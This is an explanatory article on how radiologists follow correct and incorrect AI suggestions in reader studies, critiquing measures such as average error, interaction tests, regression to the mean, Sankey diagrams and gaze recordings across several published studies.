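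Suppose an AI wrongly gives strong evidence of disease, again a factor of ten, for a group of healthy patients. The radiologists' own probabilities of disease are spread evenly between 0% and 50%, and they call a patient positive above 50%, so without AI they would be right about every patient. With the estimated weights, they would call a patient positive if their own probability was above about 34%. The AI would therefore cause them to get about a third of these patients wrong, even though they gave it only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

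An ideal reader who treated the same suggestion as new evidence would do even worse on these patients. That reader would cross the decision threshold from any initial estimate above 9% and get about 82% of these patients wrong, but would still do better across all patients, because strong evidence from a good AI is usually right. Following a wrong suggestion therefore doesn't prove that a reader gives the AI too much weight.

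The studies also differ in ways that could change how much weight radiologists give the AI. Collab-CXR's radiologists saw probabilities and had studied 50 examples of the AI's output beforehand, while the mammography radiologists saw only a category and most had never used AI. Nobody can calculate *b* for the mammography radiologists without their unaided readings, so it remains possible that they gave the AI too much weight.

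## Comparing how strongly different readers follow the AI

An average across readers can hide large differences between them. Hospitals need to know whether some radiologists resist wrong suggestions better than others, and whether explanations or a more sceptical attitude would help the rest. To find out, researchers have to compare how much the suggestion changes each group's decisions, because comparing the groups' average errors can miss the difference completely.

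### Why average error is the wrong measure

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues reported a mean error of 0.05 categories (SD 0.83) for radiologists with little experience of AI and 0.06 categories (SD 0.84) for those with more. Given that spread, the difference was far from significant (*p* = 0.82). Experience with AI seems to have had no effect on how readers responded to the suggestions.

But the mean error could not have shown such an effect, because the AI's errors cancelled out. Four suggestions were too high, by a total of five categories, and four were too low by the same total. A radiologist who copied all 30 suggestions would have had a mean error of zero, the same as one who ignored the AI and classified every breast correctly.

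Overall accuracy is only a slightly better measure, because following the AI raises accuracy when the AI is right and lowers it when the AI is wrong. Suppose one group of readers copies 30% of the suggestions, another copies 70%, and both are right in 56% of their other decisions.

| | Copies 30% | Copies 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions after a right suggestion | 69% | 87% |
| Right decisions after a wrong suggestion | 39% | 17% |
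| Gap | 30 points | 70 points |
| Overall accuracy | 61% | 68% |
| Mean error from copied suggestions | 0 | 0 |

The second group follows the AI more than twice as often, but its overall accuracy is only seven points higher. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would prefer the second group and might not notice how badly it does when the AI fails.

### Testing for an interaction

The useful comparison is between the two gaps, which differ by 40 points. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one thing (the suggestion) depends on another (the group). In a mixed-effects logistic model, it is the coefficient *β*₃:

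log[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] = *β*₀ + *β*₁*S* + *β*₂*G* + *β*₃(*S* × *G*) + reader and case effects

Here *p* is the probability of a right decision, *S* is 1 if the suggestion is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *G* is 1 for one group, such as readers with heatmaps, and 0 for the other. If *β*₃ is zero, a right suggestion multiplies the odds of a right decision by the same amount in both groups. A negative *β*₃ means the decisions of readers with heatmaps depend less on whether the suggestion is right.

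Which group of readers follows the AI more strongly can depend on the scale used to compare them. Suppose wrong suggestions lower experts' accuracy from 90% to 70% and trainees' accuracy from 60% to 35%. The effect is larger for trainees in percentage points (25 against 20) but larger for experts as an odds ratio (3.9 against 2.8). Researchers should choose a scale before they see the data, and report all four percentages so that readers can check the result on the other scale.

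The eight breasts with wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment may have been harder to read, which would widen the gap in every group. But the researchers assigned radiologists to groups at random and showed them all the same breasts, so if an interaction test found that the gap differed between groups, that would still be good evidence that heatmaps or videos had an effect. A difference between experts and less experienced radiologists would be harder to interpret, because nobody can assign experience at random and experts may cope better with hard cases.

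### No visible effect of heatmaps, case attributes or videos

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues divided their 92 radiologists into seven groups. Three groups differed in the explanations they could see. One had only the AI's suggestions, one could also open a heatmap, and one could open a heatmap and a bar chart of "case attributes". The chart showed how much features such as the shape and margin of a mass, or the patient's age, had supposedly contributed to the suggestion. The other four groups could open both the heatmap and the chart. Three of them first watched a video in which AI experts described the technology's potential, its pitfalls or both, and the fourth watched no video.

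The researchers found no significant difference in diagnostic errors among the three explanation groups or among the four video groups. If they measured those errors the same way they did when comparing readers' experience with AI, by averaging errors that were too high together with errors that were too low, the comparisons provide almost no evidence of how much the AI influenced readers.

Radiologists who had access to a heatmap opened it for 83% of mammograms, but they looked at the case attributes for more than two seconds in only 9%. The experiment therefore shows that offering the attributes made no visible difference, but it does not show whether reading them would.

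As for the videos, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues suggest that radiologists' general attitude to AI mattered less than the images and suggestions in front of them. The videos may also not have changed anyone's attitude. A short questionnaire before and after the video would help distinguish these explanations.

### What 92 readers in seven groups could detect

Even with the right test, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 13 radiologists. Each radiologist saw only eight wrong suggestions, so chance alone would give one person's gap a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. If radiologists also truly differ in how closely they follow the AI, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the group averages would need to differ by about 26 points for an 80% chance of a significant result.

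The overall gap was 50 points, so heatmaps would have had to cut it roughly in half for the study to detect their effect. Combining groups would lower the detectable difference slightly, to about 21 points. The group with all the explanations and the group that watched no video had the same materials, and together with the heatmap-only group they would make about 39 radiologists to compare with the 13 who had no heatmap. To detect a difference of 10 points, a study of this kind would need nearly 90 radiologists in each of two groups.

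### A large benefit from heatmaps in six readers

Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026) found a much more encouraging result in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*. Six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. They read the set once without AI, once with an AI-suggested category, and once with both a category and a heatmap, with at least a month between readings. For 30% of the mammograms, the researchers shifted the AI's category by one without telling the radiologists.

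The radiologists saw the AI's suggestion sometimes before making their own decision and sometimes after. The table shows how often they followed a shifted category. AuntMinnieEurope reports the counts and the adjusted odds ratios, and the crude odds ratios can be calculated from the counts.

| | Category only | Category and heatmap | Crude odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
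| AI first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) | 0.38 | 0.56 (0.44–0.71) |
| AI second | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) | 0.41 | 0.61 (0.48–0.78) |

This does not contradict the mammography experiment, because halving the AI's influence is about the smallest effect that experiment could reliably have detected. But there are several reasons to doubt that heatmaps would halve the AI's influence in a clinic.

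The order of the readings may have affected how closely the radiologists followed the AI. AuntMinnieEurope describes the three conditions as sequential, so the heatmaps apparently came last for every radiologist. By then the radiologists were reading the same mammograms for the third time and had already seen the AI suggest dozens of doubtful categories, so they might have followed it less even without heatmaps. A crossover design would have removed most of this problem. Alternatively, some radiologists could have repeated a condition. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (2022) describes a study in which four radiologists classified 200 images twice without AI, six weeks apart, to measure how consistent they were.

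The heatmaps may also have helped radiologists spot the errors. Pesapane and colleagues made them with Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a neural network's output. They shifted the category, but apparently not the output behind the heatmap. If the network rated a mass as category 4 and the researchers lowered it to 3, the heatmap would still highlight the areas that contributed most to the rating of 4, and a radiologist might notice the mismatch. When a real AI underrates a mass, its heatmap comes from the same mistaken calculation, so it is less likely to reveal the error.

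A heatmap can make a real AI error worse. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues warn that it may draw attention to the wrong area, and in the study by Rainey and colleagues, readers became less accurate on abnormal X-rays after seeing the heatmap. Testing heatmaps on an AI's own errors, instead of on shifted categories, would show whether the benefit remains.

### Unaided errors and a puzzling odds ratio

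The AI-first figure of 36.1% is not adjusted for radiologists who would have chosen the wrong category without the AI. The AI-second figure counts only radiologists who abandoned a correct first answer, but its denominator is all 180 readings, including those where the first answer was already wrong.

These differences make the two figures hard to compare. Unaided accuracy was 86.2% on the mammograms with unshifted categories. If it was the same on those with shifted categories, and half of the unaided errors happened to match the shifted category, then the AI changed the answer in about 31% of the AI-first readings where it could have, and in about 39% of such AI-second readings. The similarity between 36.1% and 33.9% is therefore weak evidence that recording a first answer makes little difference.

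However, the benefit of heatmaps would remain even if the missing subtraction were made. Removing the same number of coincidental errors from both AI-first figures would give a fall from about 29% to 11%, which is still 18 points but larger in proportion.

The adjusted odds ratios reported by Pesapane and colleagues are more puzzling because they are closer to 1 than the crude ones. They come from mixed-effects models, which normally give odds ratios further from 1. Differences between radiologists or mammograms should not explain this, because the same radiologists read the same mammograms with and without heatmaps.

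The intervals are also surprisingly narrow. With 180 readings in each condition, the crude odds ratio of 0.38 has a 95% interval of about 0.23 to 0.62. An interval as narrow as 0.44 to 0.71 would require about four times as many independent readings. Pairing each radiologist's readings of the same mammogram could narrow the interval, but probably not by that much. Both oddities would make sense if the model also included other decisions, such as those with unshifted categories. The raw counts are the safer guide to what happened in this study, although they come from only six people.

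### Does experience protect readers?

In the same study, the least experienced radiologists followed 25 of 60 shifted AI-first categories (41.7%), and the most experienced followed 18 of 60 (30.0%). Each group had only two radiologists, so one unusually trusting person could account for the difference of seven readings.

Heatmaps lowered the rate by 22 points in the least experienced pair and by about 13 in the most experienced. The difference between these reductions is eight or nine points, with a margin of error of about 22 points even if we treat every reading as independent. This is weak evidence that junior radiologists benefit more.

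Dratsch and colleagues found a bigger difference between readers. The gap in accuracy between cases with right and wrong suggestions was 23 points smaller for their five very experienced radiologists than for the inexperienced ones. If radiologists at the same level differ from one another by a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error on that difference is also about 23 points. The very experienced radiologists may also have been better at reading the mammograms with wrong suggestions, whether or not they were better at resisting the AI.

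Dusunceli Atman and colleagues avoided that second problem by assigning wrong estimates at random. The wrong estimates lowered management accuracy by 32 points among junior residents and by one point among more advanced ones. The difference between the groups is about 31 points, with a margin of error of roughly 18 points if we treat the decisions as independent. This is the best evidence that experience helps readers resist wrong estimates, although the cases were only written descriptions.

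Researchers sometimes conclude that AI advice affects two groups of readers differently without testing the difference directly. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which annotated AI advice on chest X-rays significantly improved the accuracy of internal medicine and emergency physicians, while radiologists improved only slightly. These results alone don't establish that the effect differed between the groups, which requires a test of the interaction between reader group and AI advice.

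Less experienced readers probably follow wrong suggestions more often, but experience does not reliably prevent this. The readers in Taib and colleagues' study were highly experienced, and the AI's misses still made them overlook many more cancers.

### Experience and benefit among 140 radiologists

The largest study of differences between readers seems to contradict this. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI, using data from the same project as Collab-CXR. They calculated how much the AI reduced each radiologist's average error in the probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 100. The effects ranged from an improvement of 1.44 points to a deterioration of 1.30.

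The researchers then tried to predict these effects from years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools. For the 136 radiologists who had answered a survey, they combined the three characteristics into one prediction and split the group in half by predicted benefit. The half with the higher predicted benefit improved by 0.07 points and the other half by 0.09. Neither the combined prediction nor any single characteristic predicted the effects successfully.

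These results measure how much radiologists benefited from the AI, which can differ from how closely they followed it. A radiologist who always follows the AI may gain as little as one who ignores it, if the good and bad advice cancel out. Experienced radiologists could therefore follow the AI less than inexperienced ones and still benefit equally on average. Comparing the two groups separately on accurate and inaccurate AI predictions would be a more direct test of influence. Yu and colleagues found that radiologists benefited less when the AI's error was larger, both across all findings together and for half of the individual findings.

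The study also could not rule out a moderate effect of experience, because each half's average has a margin of error of about 0.3 points. When Yu and colleagues split the radiologists by the benefit they actually received, the two halves differed by 0.83 points, which is roughly the largest difference that splitting them by any predictor could have produced.

### Why individual differences look larger than they are

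Splitting radiologists into groups by their measured gaps always produces a difference between the groups, even if they all follow the AI equally. In the mammography experiment, chance alone gives each radiologist's gap a standard deviation of about 18 points. If all 92 radiologists had a true gap of 50 points, their measured gaps would still range from about 5 to 95 points. A hospital could easily mistake those at the low end for sceptics and those at the high end for blind followers.

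Yu and colleagues reduced this problem with a method called empirical Bayes shrinkage, which moves each person's result towards the group average:

estimate = group average + *B* × (measured result − group average)

*B* = true variance ÷ (true variance + chance variance)

If radiologists' true gaps have a standard deviation of 15 points, *B* is about 0.4 in the mammography experiment. The best estimate of the true gap for a radiologist with a measured gap of 90 points is then 66 points. With more decisions per radiologist, *B* gets closer to 1 and the correction shrinks.

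### How chance can make AI seem to help weak readers

Many people expect AI to help the weakest readers most. Researchers often test this by comparing each reader's unaided score with their improvement, but the weakest readers can appear to improve most by chance, even when the AI has no effect.

Radiologists who score low unaided can appear to gain from AI because of **regression to the mean**, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be closer to average the next time. Suppose every radiologist has a 65% chance of being right about any breast, with or without AI, and each reads 30 breasts unaided and then 30 with AI. By chance, the half with the lower unaided scores will average about 58% unaided and then 65% with AI, an apparent gain of seven points. The other half will appear to lose seven points.

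The mistake comes from using the same unaided result twice, to identify the weak readers and to calculate their improvement. If skill has no real connection with benefit, a regression of improvement on unaided error will have an expected slope of

spurious slope = chance variance ÷ (true variance + chance variance)

where both variances are those of unaided error. The slope is always positive, and it is steepest when each reader interprets only a few cases.

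Yu and colleagues avoided this by using one set of cases to measure each radiologist's unaided error and a different set to measure the AI's effect. For comparison, they also ran the analysis the wrong way, using the same cases for both measurements. The table shows the AI's effect on radiologists grouped by unaided error. Positive numbers mean improvement.

| Unaided error | Same cases used twice | Separate cases |
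|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −1.15 | −0.25 |
| Second lowest | 0.08 | −0.21 |
| Middle | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Second highest | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Highest | 0.41 | −0.42 |

With the same cases, the slope was 0.36 and highly significant, and the AI seemed to harm the best readers. The slope was no longer significant with separate cases, and most of the apparent harm disappeared. The estimate for the weakest readers is still very uncertain (95% interval −2.2 to 1.1), so the AI could have helped or harmed them.

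Grouping readers by years of experience avoids this problem because their performance in the study doesn't affect which group they are in. But experience is only a rough guide to skill. To judge an individual directly, researchers need far more decisions than most reader studies collect. Measuring one radiologist's gap to within 10 points would take nearly 300 decisions, half of them with wrong suggestions. That is about ten times as many decisions as each radiologist made in the mammography experiment.

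## Tracing decision routes with logged sequences and Sankey diagrams

Two radiologists can agree with the AI equally often and still work differently. One might enter a score and then open the AI suggestion to check it, while the other opens the suggestion first and looks for something that would justify it. Researchers can tell them apart by logging each reader's steps in order, which together form a decision pathway, or route. *Socioduality* (2026), which proposes a framework for analysing exchanges between people and AI, points out that a correct final judgement can come from different routes, such as accepting a correction, checking before accepting, or rejecting the AI's answer. It recommends recording the route as well as measures such as the weight of advice.

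### From clicks to sequences

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the events to log, such as opening the AI suggestion, opening a heatmap, entering or changing a score, and submitting it.
2. Record the time of each event, counted from when the image appears.
3. Reduce each reading to an ordered sequence of events.
4. Group the sequences that will count as the same route.
5. Cross the groups with whether the AI was right and whether the final decision was right.
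6. Draw the result.

Suppose a radiologist opens the heatmap at 12 seconds and scores the left breast as category 3 at 31 seconds. The radiologist then opens the AI suggestion, which is category 4, at 44 seconds, changes the score to 4 at 52 seconds and submits it at 60 seconds. The sequence is heatmap, score 3, AI 4, score 4. The final score would show only that the radiologist agreed with the AI, but the sequence shows that the radiologist changed the score from 3 to 4 after opening the AI suggestion.

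A log can record that a reader viewed something only if viewing it takes an action. In the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, radiologists had to click to open the suggestion or the heatmap and hover over an icon to see the case attributes. But people may skip information they have to click to see, so viewing rates from such an experiment may not apply to software that shows everything at once.

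Logged times also need rules about what to count. The researchers counted a look at the case attributes only if it lasted more than two seconds, and the software closed the chart after ten seconds in case a radiologist had left it open unread. Interruptions are harder to handle. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* took reading times for chest X-rays from a hospital's image archive and excluded any above 51 seconds, because the radiologist might have been called away. Radiologists in the mammography experiment took an average of 79 seconds per mammogram, so the same limit would discard much of the data. Any limit may also remove the slow, careful readings that researchers most want to study, so they should report results with and without it.

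Researchers must also decide how much detail to keep in each sequence. A radiologist who opens the heatmap three times produces a longer sequence than one who opens it once, but the difference may not matter. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues looked only at the order in which radiologists viewed the heatmap and the suggestion, which leaves five possibilities.

| Order of viewing | Share of mammogram readings |
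|---|---|
| Heatmap, then AI suggestion | 52% |
| AI suggestion only | 23% |
| AI suggestion, then heatmap | 9% |
| Heatmap only | 8% |
| Neither | 8% |

One of the seven groups had no heatmap to open. If that group was as large as the others and opened the suggestion equally often, it accounts for about 12 of the 23 percentage points for "AI suggestion only". Among radiologists who had a heatmap, about 61% of readings went from heatmap to suggestion. Researchers should calculate viewing orders separately for groups with different options.

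### Transition tables and clusters

A transition table shows how often each event leads to each other event:

P(next event is B | current event is A) = (times B follows A) ÷ (times any event follows A)

In the mammography experiment, radiologists who opened the heatmap first went on to open the suggestion in 52 ÷ (52 + 8), or 87%, of readings. Those who opened the suggestion first went on to the heatmap in only 9 ÷ (23 + 9), or 28%. Leaving out the group without heatmaps raises the 28% to about 45%. (Here, ending the reading counts as an event.)

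Each row of the table has its own denominator, so a percentage based on ten readings can look as reliable as one based on a thousand. Researchers should also report the number of readings behind each percentage.

Saqr, Kaliisa and colleagues (2024) build such tables from event logs in *Transition Network Analysis* to study how students learn. Their method assumes that the next event depends only on the current one (the Markov assumption). This is doubtful in a reader study, because what a radiologist does after opening a suggestion probably depends on whether they have already entered a score and whether the suggestion contradicts it. Researchers can reduce the problem by defining events more narrowly, for example separating "opens a suggestion that matches the score" from "opens a suggestion that contradicts the score".

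Researchers can compare groups with a permutation test, which reshuffles the data many times to show how large a difference chance alone would produce. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) used 1,000 reshuffles for each comparison between student groups that worked with a supportive AI, a contrarian AI or neither. In a reader study, researchers should keep all of a radiologist's readings together when shuffling between groups.

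A transition table averaged across radiologists may not describe any of them. If half always open the suggestion first and the other half always open it last, the table will look as if every radiologist varies the order. Sequence clustering addresses this by sorting sequences into groups, each with its own transition table. Saqr and colleagues applied it to 10,543 chat messages from 191 students, trying between two and eight clusters. They chose four, using a statistical score that balances fit against complexity. But four clusters scored only slightly better than two, three scored worse than either, and the models with seven and eight clusters failed. Before describing clusters as types of radiologist, researchers should check that the same clusters appear when they refit the model to a different half of the readers.

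### Routes to right and wrong decisions

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also grouped the correct, too-high and too-low decisions by whether the radiologist had opened the AI suggestion and what that suggestion was. The table gives the main routes.

| Final decision | Route | Share of decisions with that result | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Opened a right suggestion | 76% | No clear pattern |
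| Right | Opened a wrong suggestion | 13% | 89 seconds |
| Right | Did not open the suggestion | 15% | 63 seconds |
| Too high | Opened a right suggestion | 46% | 95 seconds |
| Too high | Opened a suggestion that was too high | 33% | 113 seconds |
| Too high | Did not open the suggestion | 17% | 59 seconds |
| Too high | Opened a suggestion that was too low | 5% | 59 seconds |
| Too low | Opened a suggestion that was too low | 54% | 75 seconds |
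| Too low | Opened a right suggestion | 24% | 82 seconds |
| Too low | Did not open the suggestion | 18% | 67 seconds |
| Too low | Opened a suggestion that was too high | 4% | 98 seconds |

Radiologists took longest, at 113 seconds, when they opened a suggestion that was too high and then made the same type of error. They seem to have deliberated before accepting the suggestion, perhaps searching the breast for whatever the AI had supposedly found until something looked suspicious. Radiologists who followed a suggestion that was too low took about the average time, perhaps because it gave them nothing to search for.

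Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues suggest that radiologists resist wrong suggestions especially when they spend a long time on the case. That route took 89 seconds, which is above average, but radiologists who followed suggestions that were too high took even longer, so spending more time does not reliably prevent errors.

These times are only rough evidence of how carefully the radiologists thought. Each time covers a whole mammogram, so the radiologist may have spent the extra time on the other breast. Looking at the aids also takes time. When heatmaps were available, radiologists kept them open for 13% of the reading time on average, or about ten seconds.

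Some routes also depend on one or two mammograms. Every decision that was too low after a suggestion that was too high came from the tenth mammogram, and every decision that was too high after a suggestion that was too low came from the sixth or 13th. The average times for those routes may reflect the mammograms more than how radiologists responded to the AI.

### What the published Sankey diagrams plot

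A Sankey diagram connects columns of categories with bands whose widths are proportional to the number of cases they carry. *Analytical methods for identifying sequences of utilization in health data*, a 2023 review, found that researchers often use these diagrams to show how patients move through health care over time.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues drew three Sankey diagrams, one each for correct, too-high and too-low decisions. From left to right, the columns show the experimental group, how recently the radiologist had read a mammogram, how many they read a week, whether they spent more or less time than average, and the decision route.

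The columns in the published diagrams show attributes of the radiologist and the task, so the bands don't represent movement through time, though they look as if they do. The entire route is a single label in the last column. These diagrams fit Brunson's (2020) description of parallel sets plots, in which every case has one category in every column and the columns can be any attributes. He notes in *ggalluvial* that people often confuse such plots with Sankey diagrams.

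Bands connect only neighbouring columns, so the order of the columns determines which relationships are easy to see. Viewers can directly see how time spent relates to the route, but three columns separate the experimental group from the route. The group and route columns should be side by side to show whether heatmaps changed the routes.

A diagram that followed the steps of a reading could use these four columns:

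| Column | Categories | What the study logged |
|---|---|---|
| First view | Heatmap, AI suggestion, neither | When radiologists first opened each one |
| Provisional score before the suggestion appears | Right, too high, too low, none yet | The time of the first score and the number of changes |
| AI suggestion | Right, too high, too low, not opened | Whether radiologists opened it; the researchers had set its category |
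| Final score | Right, too high, too low | The submitted score |

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues describe logging when radiologists first entered a score and how often they changed it, but do not mention saving the earlier scores. The first score may therefore be lost unless the radiologist never changed it, in which case it equals the final score.

Radiologists tended to open the suggestion in the second half of the reading, so some may already have entered a score. If so, researchers could calculate a switch fraction for those readings, as in a sequential study. But the radiologists chose whether to score first, and in most readings where they opened the suggestion, they had already seen the heatmap. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps by hand, marking areas likely to be malignant in red, so a score entered after viewing one was not unaided.

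Recording each step can reveal harm that a comparison of first and last answers would miss. In the 2022 study *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, radiologists could change their answer after seeing a heatmap and again after seeing the AI's prediction and its certainty. Of the changes based only on the heatmap, 55% were wrong, compared with 37% of the other changes. Accuracy still rose from 75.0% without AI to 77.8% with all the assistance. Pesapane and colleagues' 2026 result was more favourable to heatmaps, but they showed the heatmap together with a category, so they could not separate the effects of the two.

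### Starting from the outcome

In the diagram of right decisions, 76% of the decisions came from opening a right suggestion. Each diagram includes only decisions with one outcome, so this figure does not measure how often radiologists who opened a right suggestion went on to make the right decision.

In about 62% of all decisions, the radiologist had opened a right suggestion. Even if the suggestions had made no difference to accuracy, about 62% of right decisions would therefore have come by this route. To find the success rate, researchers need to include the wrong decisions too:

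success rate = (share of right decisions that took the route × share of all decisions that were right) ÷ share of all decisions that took the route

Radiologists were right in 64% of all decisions and opened the suggestion in 84% of readings. Of the 30 suggestions, 22 were right.

right suggestion opened: (0.76 × 0.64) ÷ (0.84 × 22/30) ≈ 79%

suggestion not opened: (0.15 × 0.64) ÷ 0.16 ≈ 60%

In the diagram, the band for opening a correct suggestion is about five times as wide as the band for not opening the suggestion, but the success rates are closer, at 79% and 60%. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues report 61% for decisions made without the suggestion, close to the 60% calculated here. Radiologists chose when to open the suggestion, so the 19-point gap does not measure the suggestion's effect.

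The 79% is based on the assumption that radiologists opened right and wrong suggestions equally often. They could not know which were wrong before opening them, but they may have wanted more help with some mammograms than others. This would make little difference to the success rate. If they opened the suggestion 90% of the time for the eight mammograms where it was wrong and 77% of the time for the other seven, the success rate would be 81%. If those rates were 78% and 91%, it would be 77%.

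Converting all the routes this way gives a transition table from the suggestion to the final decision. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| What the radiologist opened | Decisions | Right | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestion | About 1,700 | 79% | 15% | 6% |
| Suggestion that was too high | About 309 | 35% | 60% | 6% |
| Suggestion that was too low | About 309 | 14% | 9% | 77% |
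| No suggestion | About 442 | 60% | 21% | 18% |

In this table, radiologists went too high after 60% of the too-high suggestions they opened, compared with 15% of the right ones. The diagram gives the opposite impression because they opened more than five times as many right suggestions. Opening a right suggestion and going above it was therefore the most common route, accounting for 46% of too-high decisions, while following a too-high suggestion accounted for 33%.

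The 35% and 14% in the "right" column are what remains after subtracting the errors, because the published share for resisting wrong suggestions cannot be correct. The three published shares of right decisions (76%, 13% and 15%) add up to 104%, which is too far from 100% to be rounding. The 13% for resisting wrong suggestions is probably the mistake. Radiologists made about 206 right decisions on breasts with a wrong suggestion, so the share would be only 12% even if they had opened every wrong suggestion. If they opened 84% of them, the share is about 10% and the three shares add up to 101%, which rounding can explain.

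If the 13% is correct, radiologists were right 37% of the time after opening a wrong suggestion. But the published errors imply a rate of at most about 25%.

Researchers can avoid this problem by showing all the decisions in one diagram, from what the radiologist saw to the outcome. They should also print the success rate beside each route.

### What the bands leave out

Even a Sankey diagram with its columns in the right order can fail to show the paths of individual cases. For the invented reader who judged mammograms from 100 women before and after seeing the AI's decision, suppose the columns are the first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer. The AI was right in 85 cases. The reader's first answer was right in 66 of these and wrong in 19, and the final answer was right in 78 and wrong in seven. The diagram doesn't show how many of those seven cases began with a right first answer.

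A viewer cannot tell whether those seven came from the 66 or the 19. Relative AI reliance, the share of wrong first answers that right advice corrected, could therefore be anywhere from 63% to 100%, and relative self-reliance anywhere from 0% to 44%. The true values are 63% and 44%, but a viewer cannot calculate them from the diagram. Colouring each band by the first answer, all the way across, would solve this.

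*DPVis* (2019), a tool for charting the progress of disease, has the same limitation, because users cannot pick out individual patients in its Sankey view. *A Survey of Approaches for Event Sequence Analysis and Visualization* (2022) describes an alternative that draws a separate line for each sequence. Such a chart would be hard to read with 2,760 decisions, but it could work well for the 30 made by one radiologist.

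The order of categories within a column matters too. Software often rearranges them to reduce the number of bands that cross, which is computationally hard. *Crossing Reduction of Sankey Diagram with Barycentre Ordering via Markov Chain* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that came within about 8% of the best possible arrangement in a test. Rearranging is reasonable for experimental groups, which have no natural order. But BI-RADS categories have one, and Brunson recommends keeping such categories in the same order in every column. A rise in score then always looks like a rise, even if more bands cross.

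People also misjudge the width of slanted bands. Hofmann and Vendettuoli (2013), in *Common Angle Plots as Perception-True Visualizations of Categorical Associations*, asked people to rank the classes aboard the *Titanic* by number of survivors, using a parallel sets plot. Only 6.2% got the order right, which appears to be one person out of 16. People tend to judge a band's width at right angles to its edges, although the chart encodes the number of cases along the column:

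apparent width = true width × cos(angle of the band from horizontal)

This version of the formula applies to charts with vertical columns. A band that slopes at 60 degrees looks half as wide as a horizontal one representing the same number of cases. When the researchers gave part of every band the same slope, 13 of 18 people ranked the classes correctly.

*Visualizing health inequality data*, guidance from 2025, nevertheless describes Sankey diagrams as easy to read and more intuitive than tables. It recommends using them for broad trends, with few stages. Both views can be right, because a viewer can easily grasp the general pattern and still misjudge which of two bands is wider. Printing the number of cases on each band would prevent that mistake.

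The width of a band shows how many decisions it contains but not how many radiologists made them, so a few people can create what looks like a strong effect of the experimental conditions. The group without heatmaps made 27% (about 72) of the right decisions reached without opening the suggestion, while the group that watched the positive video made only 1%. Four radiologists could account for all 72, because one who never opened a suggestion would make 30 decisions without it and get about 18 right.

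Sankey diagrams also have no standard way to show uncertainty. Researchers could bootstrap the routes by resampling both radiologists and mammograms, then report an interval for each band in a table beside the diagram. Saqr and colleagues use bootstrapping to remove unstable transitions.

### What gaze recordings add

A log shows that a radiologist opened a suggestion but not what they looked at afterwards. Eye tracking can record this, which is especially useful when the AI's output is always visible.

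Paalvast, Sevenster and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology AI Lab*, built a reading room that records gaze, the screens, sound, facial expressions and heart rate together. Four radiologists read 32 chest CT scans in a standard viewer and in one with manually added marks, which they were told came from AI. Average reading time hardly changed (4.1 minutes without the marks and 3.9 with them), but all four radiologists had shorter fixations with the marks. The combined recordings also captured a participant realising that they had missed a finding and turning to the other monitor to correct the report, which a log of final reports would not show.

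Shorter fixations are hard to interpret. Paalvast and colleagues see them as a sign of a more efficient search and less mental effort. Taib and colleagues also found shorter fixations with AI, but on normal mammograms that the AI had falsely marked. Researchers need to know whether the AI and the final decision were right before they can call a change in gaze efficient or careless.

Reporting software can change gaze even without AI. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025), eight residents and medical students reported the same 35 chest X-rays in three ways. The study measured agreement as Cohen's kappa between their findings and the majority view of six experts.

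| Reporting mode | Time per X-ray | Time fixating on the X-ray | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 88 seconds | 18.2 seconds | 0.58 |
| Structured template | 37 seconds | 11.3 seconds | 0.60 |
| Template filled in by AI | 25 seconds | 7.6 seconds | 0.71 |

The AI-filled template saved 63 seconds compared with free text, but 51 of those came from the template rather than the AI. None of the gaze differences between the two templates was statistically significant, but with only eight readers, this is weak evidence that AI made no difference. The four least experienced readers fixated on the X-ray for 16.5 seconds with the empty template and 8.8 with the AI-filled one. Everyone used the three modes in the same order, so practice may also explain part of the change.

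A reader can accept a suggestion in an AI-filled template by doing nothing, which makes event logs hard to interpret. An unchanged field could mean that the reader checked the finding and agreed, or that they never looked at that part of the X-ray. Gaze recordings can help distinguish the two if researchers measure fixations on each finding, but Khoobi and colleagues measured them only for the whole X-ray and the whole report.

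*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) measured gaze on individual lesions. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes around supposed lesions, and again without them at least two weeks later. When a box correctly marked a lesion, they looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer in total. Their gaze also covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs, and they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole X-ray.

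In the mammography study *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, by contrast, radiologists covered less of the breast when they used AI (9.5% of its area, versus 11.1% without it). The difference could come from the type of image or how the AI displayed its results. Matsumoto and colleagues' radiologists also always read the X-rays with the boxes first, so they may have searched faster and less widely the second time because they remembered the images.

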